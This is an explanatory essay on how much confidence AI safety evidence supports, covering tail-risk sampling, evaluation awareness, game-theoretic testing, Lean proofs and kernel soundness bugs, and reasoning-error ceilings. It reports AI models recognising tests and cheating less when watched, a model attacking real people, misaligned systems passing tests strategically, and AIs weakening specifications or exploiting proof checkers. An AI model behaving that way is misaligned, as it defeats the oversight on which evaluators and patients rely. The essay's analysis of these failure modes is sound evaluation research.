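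Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all their combinations of models and sample sizes, the figure was 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. This accuracy is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, and a developer could use the forecasts to decide where to look for trouble. They would not settle the hospital's claim, because a tenfold difference could easily make it false. The method also assumes that test and real queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues warn that ten queries may be too few to show how the extremes behave.

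Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, deliberately made failures more common and then corrected for the increase. To show why this was worth doing, they first gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when the researchers took only its most predictable answer, but 74% at least once when they took 10,000 samples.

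To reduce the number of samples needed, the researchers used importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original was to give it. For example, if the altered model gives a particular harmful answer once in 100 tries and the original gives it once in 100,000, each appearance counts as one thousandth of a failure. This technique matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, whereas plain sampling would usually have found no harmful answers.

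The correction works only if the altered model can produce every kind of harmful answer that the original can. If it almost never produces one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, with no sign that anything is missing. An automatic judge also has to recognise harm correctly. Each estimate applies only to one exact request, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. They used extreme value theory to extend their estimates to new requests, which brings back the assumption that new requests resemble the old ones. The hospital also faces a practical obstacle, because the vendor would have to give the testers access to the inside of the model.

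For still rarer events, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calculates one tiny probability by multiplying a chain of larger ones. If each of five stages on the way to a failure has a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before, the failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and testers can estimate each stage from a manageable sample. The method is meant for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It needs a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. It is therefore better suited to estimating how often a model produces a specific unwanted word than how often it writes a subtly wrong prescription, which may occur without any near misses.

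Testers also want to see realistic examples of rare failures, because they can't learn what would go wrong from a probability alone. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that produce such examples, found that no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling until real examples appear and then training a copy of the model on them. That is discouraging for the rarest failures, because testers can't use the baseline until they have found some real examples.

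### When a pass means little

All of these methods assume that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. To see what happens when it may not, the group can compare how likely a pass is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. The first probability divided by the second is the **likelihood ratio**. Bloomfield and Rushby use the logarithm of this ratio as one measure of how well evidence discriminates between a claim and its opposite. The rule for updating is short:

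**odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.**

Suppose the group starts with 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. A safe system always passes the test, and an unsafe one passes half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 2. A pass raises the odds to 18 to 1, or 94.7%, which is still short of the 98% target. To reach the target with a single pass, the group would need a test that an unsafe system passes no more than 18% of the time.

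Repeating a test adds confidence only if an unsafe system that passed once could fail the next time. If each unsafe system had a fresh 50% chance of failing every test, a second pass would raise the share of safe systems in the passing group from 94.7% to 97.3%, and a third would raise it to 98.6%. If instead half of all unsafe systems recognise the test and always pass, while the other half always fail, the first round removes every system the test can catch. The share then stays at 94.7% however many times the test is repeated. The sample without children would limit repeated testing in the same way, even with no deception involved.

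The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation. The figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which covers AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

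How informative a model's passes are depends on how much suspecting a test changes its behaviour, and the evidence on that is limited and mixed. The 96% is not a likelihood ratio, because a model could suspect a test every time and still behave exactly as it would anywhere else, in which case its passes would be no less informative.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, fell from 34% to 7%. The previous version barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work on one task, but they show how quickly such a change can spoil a test. A model that cheats 34% of the time would get through 20 runs without cheating about once in 4,000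 attempts. At 7%, it would do so nearly one time in four.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its results. Telling it the evaluation's purpose did make a difference, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted the results in opposite directions. So a test can also make a system look less safe than it is, and testers can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a fixed amount from every good result.

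Developers could measure how evaluation awareness affects each model's behavior. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, awareness of being tested was linked to a definite choice the model made, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave almost no estimate of which way those choices changed or by how much. The objection seems fair, because without that estimate outsiders can't work out how much confidence to place in a passed test.

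Failed tests are much more reliable evidence than passed ones. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, an earlier model called Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In replications, it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real. A system with a motive to look safe has no obvious reason to fail a test of its conduct on purpose. Tests of dangerous abilities are an exception, because the system may want a poor score.

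### Tests for a system that may be strategic

Game theory, the study of decisions by parties who anticipate one another, offers a way to estimate the likelihood ratio when a system might be choosing its behaviour. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical coding assistant that a company tests 1,000 times and then uses 10,000 times. Before the tests, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it would prefer to write insecure code. The company would not release the assistant if it detected a single case of insecure code during testing.

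If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in a fixed 1% of tasks, 1,000 clean tests would reduce the company's estimate of the chance that its assistant was misaligned from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant could always recognise a test and behave well in it, the same clean results would leave the estimate at 50%.

An assistant that can't tell tests from real use at all has to misbehave at the same rate in both. In the simplest version of the model, its best choice is to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing, so a pass raises the company's confidence from 50% to 73%. Running ten times as many tests would leave that 73% almost unchanged, because the assistant would misbehave a tenth as often, but it would cut the expected damage from about ten security flaws in 10,000 uses to about one. Similarly, 39,100 tests would push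 the error rate of a strategic hospital system down to about 1 in 39,100, so the hospital's claim would be true even if the system did not share the hospital's aims.

That reassuring result no longer holds if real use sometimes carries signs that no test could contain. A misaligned system can then behave well whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested, and in some versions of the model extra tests don't raise the chance of catching it. Extra tests also don't help with harm that the evaluators can't recognise. Kovařík and colleagues stress that their models are illustrations, and warn against treating the reassuring ones as descriptions of real systems.

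They propose that developers design tests assuming the system may adjust its behaviour to pass, unless there is compelling evidence that it can't. Developers should also write down in the safety case what they assume the system knows and wants, so that others can challenge it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) summarises related work by Chen and colleagues, who suggest giving an AI tasks without revealing which are tests. If the AI can't remember earlier tasks and there are enough tests, misaligned systems either slip up eventually or behave well to avoid detection. The nearest equivalent for the hospital would be to have doctors review randomly chosen live renewals during early use.

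Fudenberg and Liang suggest limiting what an AI of unknown alignment can influence. In one of their examples, a quarter of patients need a treatment, and the designer gives the AI only information that separates 1% of patients from the rest. Even a hostile AI can then cause the wrong treatment of at most 1% of patients. This kind of restriction reduces the possible loss, so the group needs less confidence, although it provides no evidence about whether the hospital's claim is true.

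## Finding what a machine-checked proof leaves uncertain

A formal proof can cover every possible case, not only those somebody tests, because it derives its conclusion from definitions and assumptions. The rules it uses are explicit enough for a program to check each step. If the hospital's vendor proves that a program never approves a dose above a certain limit, the result holds for every renewal the program could receive, including ones no tester would think of. But it holds only under the proof's assumptions, which the hospital has to judge by other means.

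Programmers and mathematicians write such proofs with software called a proof assistant. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians and that its shared library holds nearly 300,000 theorems. A core program called the kernel checks the finished proof. If the kernel works correctly, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, thinks this makes writing proofs a good task for AI, since a language model's mistakes can waste time but a sound checker won't accept a faulty proof.

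AI has also greatly reduced the time it takes to produce formal proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody is going to read a proof that long, so confidence in it depends on whether the theorem is stated correctly and whether the software that checked the proof is reliable.

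### What the hospital could prove

Nobody knows how to define "dangerous error" precisely enough to prove that a language model never makes one. The vendor could instead prove a property of a small guard program that checks each renewal the model proposes. The **specification**, the precise statement that the proof establishes, would be that the guard blocks any renewal whose dose exceeds the limit in the hospital's drug table or whose drug is on the patient's recorded allergy list. Even with a valid proof, the guard could fail to protect patients in several ways.

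| Source of doubt | What could go wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The guard passes a correct dose of a drug the patient should have stopped taking | Doctors try difficult cases against the specification |
| Model of the world | A patient's allergy list is out of date | Staff audit the records |
| Match with the running system | The hospital installs a newer version than the one in the proof | Engineers confirm the version and test it in place |
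| Trusted base | A compiler bug changes what the guard does | Engineers test the compiler or use a second one |
| Proof checker | The kernel accepts an invalid proof | An independent checker examines the same proof |

The guard alone can't establish the hospital's claim of fewer than 1 dangerous error in 10,000 renewals. Suppose the model on its own makes 2 dangerous errors in 10,000. If 60% of them are overdoses or allergy mistakes, a perfect guard cuts the rate to 0.8 and the claim is true. If only 40% are, the rate is 1.2 and the claim is false. The proof is equally good in both cases, so the hospital still needs evidence about which errors the model makes.

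### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) goes much further, proposing to prove claims about an AI system's effects on the world using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, ideally through risk limits chosen by society. A *verifier* then produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

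For the hospital, the world model would have to predict what happens to patients after each renewal, including patients who forget their pills or take something they bought elsewhere. The specification would have to define how much harm is acceptable, and to whom. The verifier could then give the hospital a figure for the whole claim, which a proof about the guard cannot provide.

Their main argument for this effort is that testers must always assume that test inputs resemble real ones. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

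The bridge comparison is a good argument for theory, but engineers can measure the strength of steel and the weight of traffic, and have done so many times. No comparable theory exists for predicting what an AI system's advice will do to a patient, let alone a society. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and they suggest using several specifications or world models at once. This protects against a mistake in one of them, but not against a hazard missing from all of them.

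Later work has had narrower goals. ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked, issued a call in May 2026 for AI-assisted proofs in cybersecurity under its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA funds Keystone, which Donaldson describes as an attempt to verify the software that runs language models for their users. That software has an unusually clear specification, because the model's next word is a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. A proof could show that the software computes this function correctly, but correct software would still reproduce any harmful advice the model gives.

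### Does mathematics rule out such proofs?

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, April 2026) seems to put a limit on the whole approach. It measures the information in a string of symbols by the string's Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*x*), which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself.

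Hasan encodes each use of an AI system (the input, the output and the policy it should follow) as a string *x*, and writes *P*(*x*) for "the output complies with the policy". His theorem concerns any formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For every large enough number *n*, such a system cannot prove any statement of the form

*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*.

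If the system could prove such a statement, a program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first proof of such a statement, and print the *x* it describes. The program would need only fixed instructions plus the number *n*, which takes about log *n* symbols to write down. So *x* would have a description much shorter than *n*, contradicting the proof that it has none.

The theorem is sound, but it doesn't support Hasan's main conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. The theorem shows only that a verifier can't prove both that a case is compliant and that it is complex, and the hospital doesn't need proof of complexity. Suppose the policy limits the dose to 40 milligrams. A verifier can compare the dose in any record with 40, however long and random the rest of the record is, so it can certify every compliant record without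 proving that any of them is complex. Hasan himself recommends attaching a separate proof to each output, which would work only if a checker could approve complex cases.

Donaldson notes that most interesting questions about programs with unbounded memory are undecidable, meaning no procedure can answer all of them correctly. Engineers deal with this by writing programs that are easy to prove things about and rejecting those they can't verify. Similarly, the guard could send any renewal it can't certify to a doctor. The hospital would lose some of the time it hoped to save, but its patients would be no less safe.

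### Proving the wrong thing

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do little harm, since a sound checker would reject any attempted proof of the statement.

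A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the target number, his version required their sum minus the target to be zero. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so the primes 3 and 3 met the requirement for every even target from 6 upwards, including 20. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, and a seventh would not have helped, because it was a valid proof of a useless statement.

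A two-line statement is easy to read, but a long one may go unchecked. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reported no known careful check of the most intricate definitions and described the proof's existence as by far the best evidence that the statement was right. That is reasonable for a famous theorem, because a wrong definition would probably make it false and so impossible to prove, but much less reasonable for a safety property, because a program can still meet a flawed specification. For example, a guard program could meet the hospital's specification while blocking every renewal or copying patient records to a stranger.

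A formal proof can also accompany a claim without proving it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in the autumn of 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume so.

A formal proof may also differ from the written argument it is meant to represent. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the proof in its paper. This mismatch doesn't invalidate the formal theorem. They also show that a faithful translation requires resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, which is harder in general than any problem a computer can solve. That result is about all possible texts, and people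 can still check one translation carefully. For the hospital, a Lean proof of the guard's safety is therefore no evidence for the other arguments in the vendor's safety case, even if the vendor presents them together.

Donaldson advises being especially careful about letting an AI write both the specification and the proof. If the vendor's AI had trouble proving that the guard checks every allergy, it could weaken the definition of "allergy" until the proof succeeded. The hospital should have its own doctors and engineers settle the specification first, and prevent the AI from changing it afterwards.

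### Faults outside the proof

The **trusted base** is everything that must work correctly for a proof to mean what people take it to mean, such as the compiler, the hardware and the kernel. A test of lean-zip, a file compression program, shows how much the trusted base can matter. Ten AI agents wrote the program in Lean and proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original.

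kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the test, which used fuzzing, or running a program on random or malformed inputs to try to make it fail. An AI agent ran about 106 million trials over roughly 19 hours. It found no memory faults in the verified code, an excellent result for this kind of software, but it found two faults elsewhere.

One bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file could specify an enormous data size, and the program would crash trying to allocate memory for it. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. A request for an extremely large block of memory made a calculation wrap around to a small number, so the program reserved about 23 bytes and then tried to write far more. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.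 A developer had proposed a fix when the post appeared.

A reader commenting on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* suggests writing the program in the proof assistant's own language to avoid a gap between the program and its formal description, which would leave only compiler bugs, as with any other language. This removes one source of error, but lean-zip was written that way and was still affected by the fault in its runtime.

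The compiler can also undermine the proof itself. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* exploited a disagreement between Lean's logical definition of extracting part of a text and the compiled code that does it. For one character at an impossibly distant position, the definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code gave the whole original. A proof using both results could conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining disagreement within five days. The kernel was not at fault. The proof had used an option that adds the compiler to the trusted base, and this was visible in Lean's list of the proof's assumptions.

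In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) tried to make the trusted base as small as possible and to list whatever remained. His AI agents built verified checkers for the output of automated reasoning programs, and he planted defects to see which would get through. The verified checkers rejected every false proof, but the ordinary software around them had six gaps. In one attack, a checker correctly rejected a proof but then printed that the proof was verified. The hospital's guard could fail in the same way if it correctly blocked an overdose but the pharmacy's screen showed "approved".

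### The kernel bugs of 2026

A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a contradiction, which is serious because any statement can then be proved. In March 2026, an AI-assisted search found seven separate proofs of a falsehood in Rocq, an older proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel.

Even so, release notes from Lean (2026) describe a soundness bug in Lean's kernel that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs. The developers released a fix on 22 July.

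Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats. Mathematicians have long suspected that this always leads to 1, whatever positive whole number it starts from. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, wrongly accepted the disproof.

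Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. When Lean's kernel processed certain complicated definitions, it dropped some of their parts without checking them. Nanoda checked those parts, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug that made it miss a wrong name. The proof put an expression that this version would accept in a part that Lean's kernel dropped. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, although he couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

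Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem on 28 July, and de Moura's team proposed a fix an hour later and released it that day. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so users needed current versions of both programs. De Moura's team also added the exploit to a public set of tests for kernels and set comparator's online version to run a second check with nanoda by default. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes, which the team fixed.

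Neither the postmortem nor Lean's release notes report that any accepted theorem had depended on these bugs. This was unlikely to happen by accident, because the bugs in the postmortem could be reached only by sending specially made definitions straight to the kernel, and Lean's ordinary input process would have caught the faulty definition in the Collatz file. Anyone worried about an older proof can also run it through the corrected checkers, which is far easier than repeating a flawed clinical trial. These are good reasons to trust the theorems people already rely on, but they offer little assurance about a new proof from an AI that has a reason to cheat.

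### What a second checker adds

Suppose a kernel wrongly accepts 1 bad proof in 1,000, and so does a second checker. If their errors are independent, both accept the same bad proof only once in a million times:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that 10% of each checker's errors come from faults they share, perhaps because both programmers misunderstood the same rule. If each checker accepts 1 bad proof in 1,000, the shared faults let 1 in 10,000 past both. Their other errors coincide less than once in a million times, which hardly changes the total. The second checker therefore reduces the hospital's risk of accepting a bad proof by a factor of ten instead of a thousand. A third checker with the same shared faults would add almost no protection. Cutting the shared portion of errors from 10% to 1% would reduce the two-checker total to about 1 in 90,000.

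Although the 10% figure is invented, real Lean kernels have shared faults. The alternative kernel lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its programmers had copied that part of the official design. Lean's notes on a later release describe another soundness bug that let a false proof through both the official kernel and nanoda, another alternative kernel. The developers believe lean4lean did not have that bug. Philipp points out that nearly all his AI agents used the same model, so they could make the same mistakes in specifications and reviews even when they worked separately.

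People disagree about how useful independent checkers have been. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. He compared using one to towing a spare car that turns out to have broken down too. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the additional kernel mistakes that Selsam had found. Lean's notes also list some bugs that could get past comparator unless the user ran an external checker such as nanoda. Paulson's objection therefore looks too strong now, though the Collatz case shows why nobody should assume that using two checkers reduces the chance of error to one in a million.

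As with the 1,000 vendors' systems, confidence in a proof that passes also depends on what share of the submitted proofs are bad. If an AI submits 999 bad proofs for every good one, the two checkers will accept about 0.1 bad proofs for each good one, so about 9% of the accepted proofs will be bad.

A cheating AI makes matters worse because it searches for a bad proof that will pass instead of producing bad proofs at random. Once it finds a usable bug, the chance of acceptance is close to 100% until somebody fixes the bug. If it takes 1,000 hours to find a bug in each checker, finding both takes about 2,000 hours. The second checker therefore only doubles the attacker's work, whereas the independence calculation predicted a thousandfold improvement. The attacker must also fit both exploits into one proof, but the Collatz file did that. Openwall (2026), a security site, quotes de Moura as saying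 that this will keep happening.

A second checker is still worth having because it takes few resources to run, catches many faults, and forces an attacker to find more bugs. How much confidence it adds depends mainly on whether anyone had a reason to search for those bugs, and the hospital can't learn that from the checkers' error rates.

### A bet on whether experts would notice

In September 2026, two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on whether a flawed proof would get past experts. One predicted that within a year, somebody would publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passed the checking tool comparator and appeared to settle an important question. For the prediction to come true, at least two experienced Lean programmers also had to discuss the proof, and the flaw had to take at least 48 hours to find. The flaw could be a software bug or a subtly wrong statement.

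The bettor who expects this to happen has worked in cybersecurity. He argues that AI companies want to train models on problems a computer can mark automatically, and that Lean proofs are ideal for this. Such training rewards whatever passes, and it has repeatedly produced models that cheat. A model that learned to fool both Lean and the company's monitoring might also be able to fool human reviewers. He adds that security people learn never to assume they have thought of every attack.

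The other bettor, who writes and reviews code for Lean's mathematical library, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he is betting that people will catch it quickly. Experts can inspect a suspicious Lean proof in many ways, and an exploit that survives one inspection usually fails another. For example, if someone writes out the faulty Collatz definition as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it immediately. Most tricks also require unusual commands that stand out, and experts can examine the exported proof as plain data without running any of the attacker's code.

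He has the better case on kernel bugs, since reviewers who looked at the Collatz proof could tell it was a cheat. Wrong statements are a bigger threat to his side of the bet, and he concedes he gave them less thought. A mistake somewhere in thousands of lines of definitions requires no unusual commands and breaks no rule of logic, so the inspections he relies on might not reveal it.

The hospital's position is weaker than either bettor assumes. Experts start checking a disproof of a famous conjecture within days, but none might check a vendor's proof about a prescription guard. The hospital would have to pay someone to read the specification, rerun the proof, and confirm that its servers run the program that the proof covers.

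## Allowing for mistakes in the reasoning itself

Suppose the hospital's statistician reports 99.9% confidence in the claim, above the group's 98% target. That figure leaves out the chance that one of the test's assumptions is wrong, so the group has to estimate that chance separately.

### A probability that depends on an argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability *if the expert's argument is sound*. A decision-maker also has to count the case in which the argument is flawed:

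P(claim) = P(claim | sound) × P(sound) + P(claim | flawed) × P(flawed).

The vertical bar means "if the argument is". P(claim | flawed) is above zero because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

Suppose the hospital group gives the statistician's argument a 97% chance of being sound. If the claim would still be 50% likely under a flawed argument, the group's confidence is

0.999 × 0.97 + 0.50 × 0.03 = 98.4%,

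which meets the target. If the claim would be only 20% likely, the second term shrinks and the result is 97.5%, which misses it. In money, the group would expect to gain about 0.4 million dollars in the first case and lose about 0.5 million in the second. The break-even value is about 37%.

So the decision depends on a number that isn't in the statistician's report. To estimate it, the group can imagine learning that the argument has a serious mistake, but not what the mistake is. It would then have to rely on whatever else it knows, such as how often similar systems from similar vendors meet such a limit.

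The correction matters most for extreme probabilities. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the report had put the chance at 10%, the same doubt would hardly have changed the estimate.

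### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was flawed because nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error in which one program used imperial units and another used metric ones.

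The hospital group could build up its 97% in the same way. It might give 99.9% to the statistical theory, 98% to the assumption that the sample resembles future patients, and 99% to the calculations. Multiplying these gives about 97%.

There are no good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues used error rates from other kinds of work. Journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. According to one statistical model, they would have retracted between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received the scrutiny of the top ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Ord and colleagues considered 1 in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a single simple calculation.

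None of these rates measures quite the right thing. Many of the errors in the journals were slips in rounding or copying, which often leave the conclusion intact, while many seriously flawed papers never get retracted. A single gap can also invalidate a whole argument. *Retraction Note* (2026) reports that a referee found a gap in a computer science paper's proof of one lemma, an intermediate result on which all the paper's other results relied. The group should therefore treat 97% as a rough judgement and check whether its decision would change at 95% or 99%.

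### The collider case

In 1999, physicists assessed the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle collider near New York, would produce "strange matter" that could convert the whole planet into more of it. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were more than about 1 in 1.5 million per year, the possibility of error would then add more risk than the published figure.

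The safety case had a flaw. It relied on high-energy cosmic rays having struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, that the Earth's survival is poor evidence, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected upper bound on the risk, 1 in a trillion per year, was lower than the original, so the conclusion still held even though the argument for it had failed.

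The reasoning about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, changed more often. Johnson (2017), a legal scholar, traces the changes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999, physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might make them. In 2003, a report from CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, argued that any black holes would evaporate at once, but a year later a pioneer of evaporation theory questioned this. CERN then commissioned new work, which appeared in 2008 and relied heavily on the behaviour of dense stars.

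Ord and colleagues asked what would justify switching on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). They assumed society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. Since a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, its probability would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

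That conclusion is reasonable, but the calculation depends heavily on a probability that Ord and colleagues admit nobody knew how to estimate. Someone who thought black holes were very unlikely to be dangerous, whether or not the report's argument held up, could have put that probability far below 0.15%. The LHC started up in 2008 and has not destroyed the Earth, but that doesn't show that CERN's decision was sound at the time.

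### The confidence ceiling

More testing can raise P(claim | sound), but at best to 100%. Substituting that into the formula gives the **confidence ceiling**, the highest confidence the argument can support:

ceiling = 1 − P(flawed) × (1 − P(claim | flawed)).

With a 3% chance of a flaw and a 20% chance that the claim is true anyway, the hospital's confidence in the claim can be at most 1 − 0.03 × 0.80, or 97.6%. The group is already at 97.5%. Even if doctors reviewed a million more renewals, the group would still miss its target unless the results also made it more confident in the argument. Raising the chance that the argument is sound from 97% to 97.7% would be enough, and an independent check of the spreadsheet might do that in an afternoon.

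Higher targets are much harder to reach. In the earlier example with a possible loss of 98 billion dollars, the group could tolerate only a 1 in 49,000 chance that the claim was false. If the claim would still have a 50% chance of being true when the argument for it is flawed, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 1 in 24,500, and few arguments of any length are that reliable.

Even so, people are rightly more confident than that about many things. Ord and colleagues accept that probabilities below 1 in a million can be trustworthy, since running a lottery depends on them. The formula allows for this when a claim would be very likely even if one particular argument for it failed. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the group could reach the 1 in 49,000 level if the claim would still be 98% likely when the argument is flawed. That 98% seems hard to justify for a new AI system with a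 short record.

Johnson treats the chance that the LHC's safety assessment was flawed, perhaps 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, as most of the "total ceiling on risk". This is a fair upper limit but possibly a very loose one, because it leaves out how unlikely disaster would be even if the assessment were flawed. Johnson's point about Michelangelo Mangano, an author of the 2008 analysis, is stronger. Mangano spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that a certain kind of star would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. The reasoning is far more likely than that to contain a mistake, so the tiny number adds almost nothing to anyone's confidence.

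### Why probability theory doesn't cover doubt about a calculation

Ordinary probability theory makes no allowance for the chance that the statistician made a mathematical mistake. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues apply this rule in *Logical Induction* (2016) to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating anything. The reasoner must be equally sure of every theorem and of the output of every program that eventually stops.

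No real reasoner can meet this standard. Calculations take time, and no program can work out, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. People have to give some probability to a theorem before they know it is one, and the usual rules don't determine what that probability should be.

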